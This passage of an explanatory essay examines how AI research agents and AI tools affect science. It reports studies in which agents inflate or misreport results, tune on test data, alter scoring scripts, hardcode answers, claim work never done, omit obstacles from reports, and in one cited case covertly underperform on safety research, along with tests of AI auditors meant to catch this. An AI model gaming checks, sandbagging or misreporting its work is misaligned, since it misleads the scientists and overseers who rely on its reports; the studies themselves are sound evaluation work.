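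The researchers then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. A method that found the true rule would now score about 80% or 70%, and a proper test on the full data could hardly give a higher score. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97% once. It got these scores without looking at the test labels, by testing its method on part of the data or on a new dataset it had made, and its papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would see 100% as a very good result rather than an impossible one.

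Both programs also choose which of their experiments to write up. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 sets of five finished experiments to choose from, 200 times in all. When the experiment with the best training scores also had the best test scores, the program chose it 82% of the time. When the researchers reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, the program chose that experiment 31.5% of the time. It chose the one with the worst training scores 49% of the time, though it had never chosen that one before. Machine-learning researchers hold test data back until the end so that the test score fairly estimates performance on new data. Choosing the experiment with the best test score tends to overstate that performance, because the highest of several scores is often partly luck, and the finished paper leaves out the other experiments.

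Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such faults when given instructions on what to look for. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They planted rare faults by hand. The table gives the share of projects that the model classified correctly.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
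| Choosing test datasets that flatter the method | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Using a misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best of several experiments | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. With the logs and code it did much better, flagging 78% of the faulty projects, but it also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 in every 1,000 papers had a given fault, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 of the other 900. Fewer than a quarter of the 348 flagged papers would have the fault, and a person would have to check them all. A newer model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues did not test human auditors.

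### Papers that did not match their own logs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, looked for faults that nobody had planted. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 studies that would follow up their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. An AI model used the scientists' answers to draft the conditions that a good follow-up must meet, and the scientists corrected the drafts. Nine AI agents, which could read the conditions beforehand, each wrote a paper for every follow-up and handed in their code and logs.

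None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed at least one honesty condition. In 90, the paper and its code did not match. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. This standard is strict, since a single failed condition fails the paper. But requiring only 90% of the honesty conditions raises the number of passing papers from 21 to just 31, and six of the nine agents still have no passing papers.

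The newer models did better. No paper by Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 or Fable 5 passed the honesty check, whereas four by the later Opus 5.5 and eleven out of 15 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a model may miss the same things when judging a paper as when writing one.

The researchers read the logs of 64 papers themselves. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete or correct. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four kinds of function at two sizes, but its launch script included only the larger size. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but took the list of required runs from the script instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 runs out of 41 although four planned runs had never started. Similarly, the lead agent at Brookhaven confirmed a setting without checking that it had any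 effect.

In 21 of the 64 cases, the agent had replaced the required work with something smaller or easier without permission. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) described a more selective change, in which the company's model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The blogger thezvi also noted this finding in *AI #194*.

Some false numbers first appear in the write-up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 mini, a small model, reported that cutting half the connections in a neural network had reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules. Anyone who opened the file its code had produced could see that the figure was 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the cut. The model had halved this number in its prose because it assumed that a chip would skip the missing connections.

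Few readers will open an agent's log, and the agent's report is a poor guide to where to look in it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving things out is not itself a fault, since a report that listed everything would be as long as the log. But nearly a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as that all tests had passed, which a list of actions often cannot confirm. Reports may also omit bad news. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

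### Agents that kept their own score

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions under which agents worked instead of inspecting the papers afterwards. They asked agents to improve published machine-learning models that scientists use, for example to detect dead trees in images or to predict how a molecule behaves. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agents had the original code and all the data, and reported their own scores. In five tasks the scores were badly inflated. Agents tested on a favourable part of the data, tuned their models on the test set, altered the scoring script, or typed the right answers into the program. Zhong and colleagues point out that this need not be malicious, because published code often has no fixed test set and no clear definition of the score.

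They then cleaned up the code for 25 tasks and gave four agents only the training and validation data, with 12 hours per run. On every benchmark, at least one of the four improved the results. A separate agent ran the finished models on the hidden test set, and another read the logs for signs of cheating and flagged nothing.

An auditor may flag nothing because it cannot detect cheating, so Zhong and colleagues calibrated the auditors with logs from the pilot in which they already knew that an agent had cheated. Auditors built on three families of model caught every known case, and people who read a sample of the clean runs agreed that they contained no cheating. This calibration covers only the kinds of cheating that somebody had already recognised.

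The study cannot separate the effect of auditing from those of the tidier code and the hidden test set. The hidden test set probably accounted for most of the combined effect, since an agent cannot tune a model on data it cannot read. It also takes little effort to set up and, like the known vials in an automatic sampler, has to be in place before the run begins.

### What Carl's reviewers knew

In 2025 reviewers for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted three of four papers by Carl, an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute. The review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the reviewers also did not know that one of the authors was an AI system. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. Luo and colleagues add that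 Carl's human supervisors had to verify its output before the experiments, before the writing and at the end. The reviewers were therefore judging the work of Carl and its supervisors together.

The acceptances show that such papers can meet a workshop's standard. They provide little evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, because nobody had planted any to count. The AI Scientist v2, the program that reported impossible scores, also had a paper accepted at an ICLR workshop that year. That paper may have been sound, but reviewers working from a manuscript would have had little chance of noticing a swapped dataset. Hiding who wrote a paper is the fairest way to compare quality, but it is unsuitable for oversight, because a reviewer who does not know that an agent ran the experiments has no particular reason to ask for its logs.

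Human reviewers also miss many errors in papers written by people. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three. *Nature*'s reviewers also passed the A-Lab paper, which later had to be corrected. So it would be unreasonable to reject AI-produced research because some errors get through.

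Even if reviewers find three errors in nine whoever wrote the paper, twice as many papers will leave twice as many errors in print. The person who signs the paper may also be unaware of an error made by an agent. If an agent uses half the data without saying so, the only trace is in a log, whereas a student who did the same would know and might admit it when a colleague asked.

### AI reviewers

AI systems could help catch errors, partly because they read code that people skip. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One said that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code, and that if the AI reviewer was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another was impressed that the AI reviewer had found a paper's scripts online and examined them closely.

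Some of these experts did not check the criticism themselves, though. One relied on Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to confirm a point. Another wrote that the AI reviewer "seems to be correct" but had not read all of the code.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested whether AI models could find defects in 81 pieces of scientific code that had failed scientists' own numerical checks. Models from two families read each piece a total of sixteen times. All sixteen readings missed 7 pieces in one version of the experiment and 19 in the other. For most of these, two raters judged that the written description did not make clear what the code was supposed to do. Some of the "defective" code may have been right, because other experts had found contradictory instructions and faulty reference answers in the same collection. More readings will not help if the correct result has not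 been specified clearly enough.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Logs and code can reveal faults in completed work, but they can't show that the research question was poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weak ones. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. The models had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

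The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and the weakest did so 41% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and guessing could have produced all the other models' scores. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But no model has come close to the researchers, even though the same models have improved quickly at mathematics and coding. Some models also changed their estimate by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

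The human figure is also limited to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because somebody was sure about them. Without that selection, and before the discussions, researchers agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The estimate is indirect, since it often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. When the same colleague had scored both, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

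A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave both people and models too little time. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A supervisor deciding how a student will spend a year would take longer. The test also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were useful. If the ten researchers shared a mistaken preference, a model that ranked the proposals correctly would lose marks.

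### Relying on a wrong answer

People can follow a machine's mistake even when they have the evidence in front of them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI program. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

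Diagnosing from x-rays resembles the fourth step of research, reading the result. Scientists usually have more time than radiologists, and they often plan to build on the result, which gives them a reason to doubt it. But a scientist who asks an agent for a finished analysis may never look at the image.

Correcting a false report takes further work after someone has noticed it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that a correction typically took three messages from the programmer and nearly six minutes of the agent's time. In one case in ten, the programmer had to send at least nine messages. One follow-up revealed that a change had never reached its intended destination. These figures cover only reports that someone questioned, so they cannot show how often false reports go unquestioned. Software is also quick to run again, whereas the doctoral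 student who implants sensors in rats would need months to repeat an experiment.

### From the test to the laboratory bench

In Luo and colleagues' audit, the auditor had a description of each fault, and half the projects contained that fault. A working laboratory has no such description and no warning that a fault may be present, and if faults are rare, people stop looking for them. Laboratory staff also have deadlines, and some cannot stop a run even when they suspect a problem. For these reasons, the tests probably make checking look easier than it is.

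The logs are also more complete in computational research. Lee and colleagues chose only problems that an agent could solve in code, so that nearly everything the agent did left a file. Full logs might help an auditor much less in a place like the Rhodes Lab, where Rosalyn found the clumped yeast by eye.

In another respect, the tests overstate how many errors go uncaught. They count an error as missed if a checker doesn't find it in one sitting, but laboratories often find errors weeks later, when the next experiment fails or another group cannot use the result. Robert Palgrave, for example, questioned the A-Lab's materials only after publication. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because errors that nobody finds can't be counted.

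One way to measure how many errors a research group catches is to plant some and count how many it finds. In a similar test in 2010, a few members of the LIGO gravitational-wave collaboration secretly fed a false signal into the detectors. Their colleagues, who knew that such a test might come, found the signal, analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning in 2011 that it was fake. A laboratory could likewise occasionally alter one of its AI agent's results, record each change in a sealed file, and count how many its scientists catch before opening the file.

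## What publication data and surveys show about who sets the questions

To find out whether AI is changing what whole fields study, researchers have used publication records, surveys and interviews. Publication records cover millions of papers but rarely explain why anyone picked a subject. In surveys and interviews, people give their reasons, but only a few people answer.

### Forty-one million papers

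*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The study left out computer science and mathematics because most papers that develop AI methods appear there.

A language model identified the papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. It was first trained on examples from eight AI journals and conferences. It then rated every journal in the database, and papers from those it rated as mostly about AI became the examples for a second round of training. As a check, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels, about what it would score if seven in eight of the papers it flagged used AI and it flagged seven in eight of the papers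 that did.

The study flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. It would miss a biologist who had a chatbot write some code but didn't mention it in the abstract. But one of the most common methods it found was principal component analysis, a statistical technique many scientists wouldn't call AI.

To measure the range of topics, a second model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which works as a position in space. Papers on similar subjects end up close together. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found their average position *c*, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

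knowledge extent = largest distance from *c* to any paper in the sample

They did this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Their extent was also smaller in each of the six disciplines, and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller fields.

Hao and colleagues also checked whether papers that cite the same original work cite one another. In each pair of such papers, they looked at whether the later one cited the earlier. This happened 22% less often when the original was an AI paper. The team describes the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

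Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

### Other explanations for the narrowing

According to the study's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%. But that figure compares papers that use AI with other papers in the same fields, not science before AI with science after it. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so those papers could cluster tightly while other research stayed as varied as before. Science as a whole narrows only if the scientists who adopted AI would otherwise have studied more varied topics, and publication data can't show what they would have studied.

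Some of the narrowing may also come from how it was measured. AI abstracts tend to share terms such as "neural network", which could bring two papers closer together even if one is about skin cancer and the other about asteroids. Comparing AI papers with papers that share some other technique, such as mass spectrometry, would show how much this matters. The extent depends entirely on the single most distant paper in each sample. A second measure without this weakness, how evenly the papers spread across topics, was also lower for AI papers.

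The individual gains have a different problem because, at least in the career analysis, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper. If AI papers were distributed at random among scientists, someone with 4 papers would have a 3% chance of having written one, and someone with 40 papers would have a 26% chance. Prolific scientists would then be more likely to count as AI users even if AI had done nothing for them. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for AI users, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

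The researchers attribute the narrowing to AI's need for data. How much AI scientists used on a topic had almost nothing to do with its popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, but seemed to depend heavily on how much data was available. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that other people had already worked out, and the A-Lab took its targets from a database. Scientists who want the benefits of AI therefore have a good reason to choose subjects with plenty of data. The project's web page, the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, blames local incentives that push scientists to "optimize what's already known".

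On this account, each scientist still decides what to study, and the field narrows without anyone deciding that it should. The databases affect those choices, which makes them actors in Callon's sense, but like the scallops in his study, they don't choose the questions.

The data end in March 2025 and mostly concern older kinds of machine learning. They therefore show little about agents that propose hypotheses themselves.

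### Producing more and understanding less

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, expected a narrowing of this kind in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They argue that scientists want AI to make up for their own limits, such as too little time to read and a tendency to see what they hope to see. But people who rely on a knowledgeable partner easily mistake the partner's knowledge for their own. Scientists who rely on AI may therefore believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also think they have considered every hypothesis when they have considered only those the tool can test, or wrongly assume that the tool has no point of view.

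Messeri and Crockett argue that if many scientists rely on the same few AI tools, the result is a scientific monoculture. Questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others, and the viewpoint built into the tools replaces those of a varied group of people. The problem gets worse when scientists mistakenly think they have looked everywhere, because they see no reason to look further. They still decide what to study but are less likely to notice what they have left out.

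At a March 2026 panel, Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), Messeri said that the two had expected to wait about five years to see whether they were right, but that after only two years there was "ample empirical evidence" that some of the changes were happening. Messeri's main example was using language models in place of human participants in psychology. Researchers justify this by showing that the models behave like people in economic games such as the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share with another. But psychologists had spent decades simplifying what a participant does, first with chin rests, then with a mouse and screen, and then with paid workers online. In Messeri's view, a model can pass for a participant because the participant's role had already been reduced to clicking and typing.

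This is a good example of AI reinforcing a narrow question that people had already chosen. The argument covers only one field, though, and psychologists could reply that clicking and typing were always enough for some questions.

The publication study comes closest to a large test of the monoculture half of the argument, though it has the problems described above. It doesn't test the illusions, since counting papers can't show what their authors understood. For that, someone would have to ask scientists to explain a result or predict the next one, with and without AI help, and compare how well they did with how confident they were.

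### What researchers report

Douglas (2025) interviewed 18 people at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and analysed 16 of the interviews in *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*. The interviewees worked on laboratory robots, computer-aided design, conservation, materials and synthetic biology. They liked automation mainly for practical reasons such as speed and safety, and several said it left them more time to plan experiments. They were more hesitant about letting software analyse the data. One engineer who builds automated laboratories for others was unwilling to automate any of the analysis.

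In most of these interviews, people kept the first and fourth steps and handed over the work in between. The conservation researchers described a less obvious way to lose some control of the question. Their programs usually find the best plan for one objective, but managers of endangered species have several competing objectives, some of which aren't in the model. According to one researcher, the managers dislike having their agency taken away, and they often set the optimal plan aside and "take the vibe". They could overrule the program because they were the ones who had to act on its advice.

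Douglas looked for people who already used or built automation and then asked them to suggest others, so scientists who had decided against it are mostly missing. The interviews ran from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to May 2023, and most of what people said was about robots and older forms of machine learning.

The change has been more abrupt for mathematicians, because AI now proves theorems. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that 9% had become more likely to stay and about 76% felt less motivated to do research.

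The written answers show more about how AI affects the choice of questions. One respondent had given up on at least two projects because working on a well-known conjecture now felt risky. An AI system might solve it in one attempt after someone had spent two months on it. Another had stopped listing open problems at the end of papers, and several shared less of their unfinished work. A few said that a partial result was no longer worth publishing, or that it was hard to justify building up a theory slowly when AI might solve the test problem first. These respondents were acting on their own guesses about what an AI system, or a stranger using one, would do next, and nobody had told them to change subject.

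Other respondents found that AI widened their choices. One now worked on several projects at once. Another was less daunted by unsolved problems because AI always offered somewhere to start, but had missed some obvious observations that weren't among its suggestions: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". This is close to Messeri and Crockett's illusion of having considered everything, although this mathematician eventually noticed it.

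Brandenberger and colleagues do not present their survey as rigorous. They sent out a Google form through colleagues and department mailing lists, and it spread by word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to fill it in. The response rate is unknown. Most respondents worked in the United States, and about 85% were graduate students. The survey closed on 8 October 2026, and almost everyone had answered before OpenAI released its large batch of proofs on 6 October. The survey recorded only career plans, and it would take a few years of hiring records to show how many of the 69.9% really left.

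### arXiv's limit on submissions

Most mathematicians and physicists post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable but don't referee it. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

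In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced on the archive's behalf that each person may submit at most two new papers a month from 1 October 2026, and called the limit a "stopgap". Before AI, Boboris explains, one person could write only so many papers, and moderators could pick out anyone who submitted far more.

Two details show that the limit protects the moderators' time. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards it, since somebody had to read them. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns uploading, and five colleagues could post ten papers a month this way. The limit also applies regardless of a paper's quality. Under an earlier rule aimed more directly at bad work, authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains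 unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

Before other scientists can accept a result, they have to find the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says that he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. If many mathematicians do the same, these tools will influence which results they build on and so which questions they ask next. The archive's limit does not address this, except perhaps by reducing the number of papers.

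In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth criticises companies, funders and policymakers for trying to speed up science without asking what slows it down. He quotes a comparison of their approach to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth. At the archive, the bottleneck is a group of volunteers.

### Who owns the models, data and laboratories

The companies that own the strongest models choose which problems to run them on. For a while they may be the only ones who can, because they use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them. They also have the computers. Aaj Tak reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which equals one agent running continuously for about a century. Few universities could pay for this. In the mathematicians' survey, 62% of those with an AI subscription paid at least part of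 it themselves, and 12% had free access from an AI company.

But mathematicians posed the problem, and OpenAI decided only when to attempt it and how much computing power to use. That choice still affected other people, since some of the young mathematicians are now avoiding famous problems. I know of no evidence that OpenAI wanted anyone to drop a project.

The companies have since made some concessions. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pledged a total of $15 million to a fund for mathematicians, and that OpenAI set up a group to advise on its mathematical work. OpenAI doesn't have to follow the rules that mathematical bodies have drawn up for using AI. Its advisers can notice problems, but they can't stop a project unless OpenAI lets them.

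A company that owns a model doesn't always control the research question. In the Brookhaven experiments, Anthropic owned the model that all five agents ran on, but the scientist at the beamline decided what to look for and changed the aim halfway through. Anthropic influenced the work in the way Lee describes, through choices that the laboratory adopted along with the software. In the protein runs, OpenAI owned the model and Ginkgo owned the robots, and the two companies set the goal together.

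The US government has been much more open about wanting to set the questions. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal research data, AI models and robot laboratories. The order requires the energy secretary to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, critical materials and biotechnology. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

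This is evidence of intent, because the order states which subjects the government wants and who must write the list, but it isn't yet evidence of influence. Scientists at the national laboratories were already working on fusion and materials, and governments have long chosen research priorities, as American agencies did when they funded the search for TRF. To show that the programme changed anyone's question, somebody would have to compare what these laboratories studied before and after it, allowing for what they had already planned.

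Ownership in the Genesis Mission is also divided. The government owns most of the laboratories and much of the data, and the companies own their models. A scientist whose problem isn't on the list might still get time on the robots, or might find that nobody has built a model that suits it. That lack of a suitable model would resemble the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

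Data may be moving towards the companies as well. Nicole Nelson, who studies science and technology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said on the Data & Society panel that scientists are now recording previously unwritten manual skills in machine-readable form. Nelson worries that powerful companies are best placed to use this knowledge, but doesn't predict what they will do with it. The laboratory scientists Nelson has met at AI events often come reluctantly, for fear of being left behind. Nelson finds it ironic that their participation helps bring about the future they fear.

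Readers could judge the companies' role more easily if the companies published how they pick problems. A list of successes, like OpenAI's October release, doesn't show who chose the problems or which ones they passed over.
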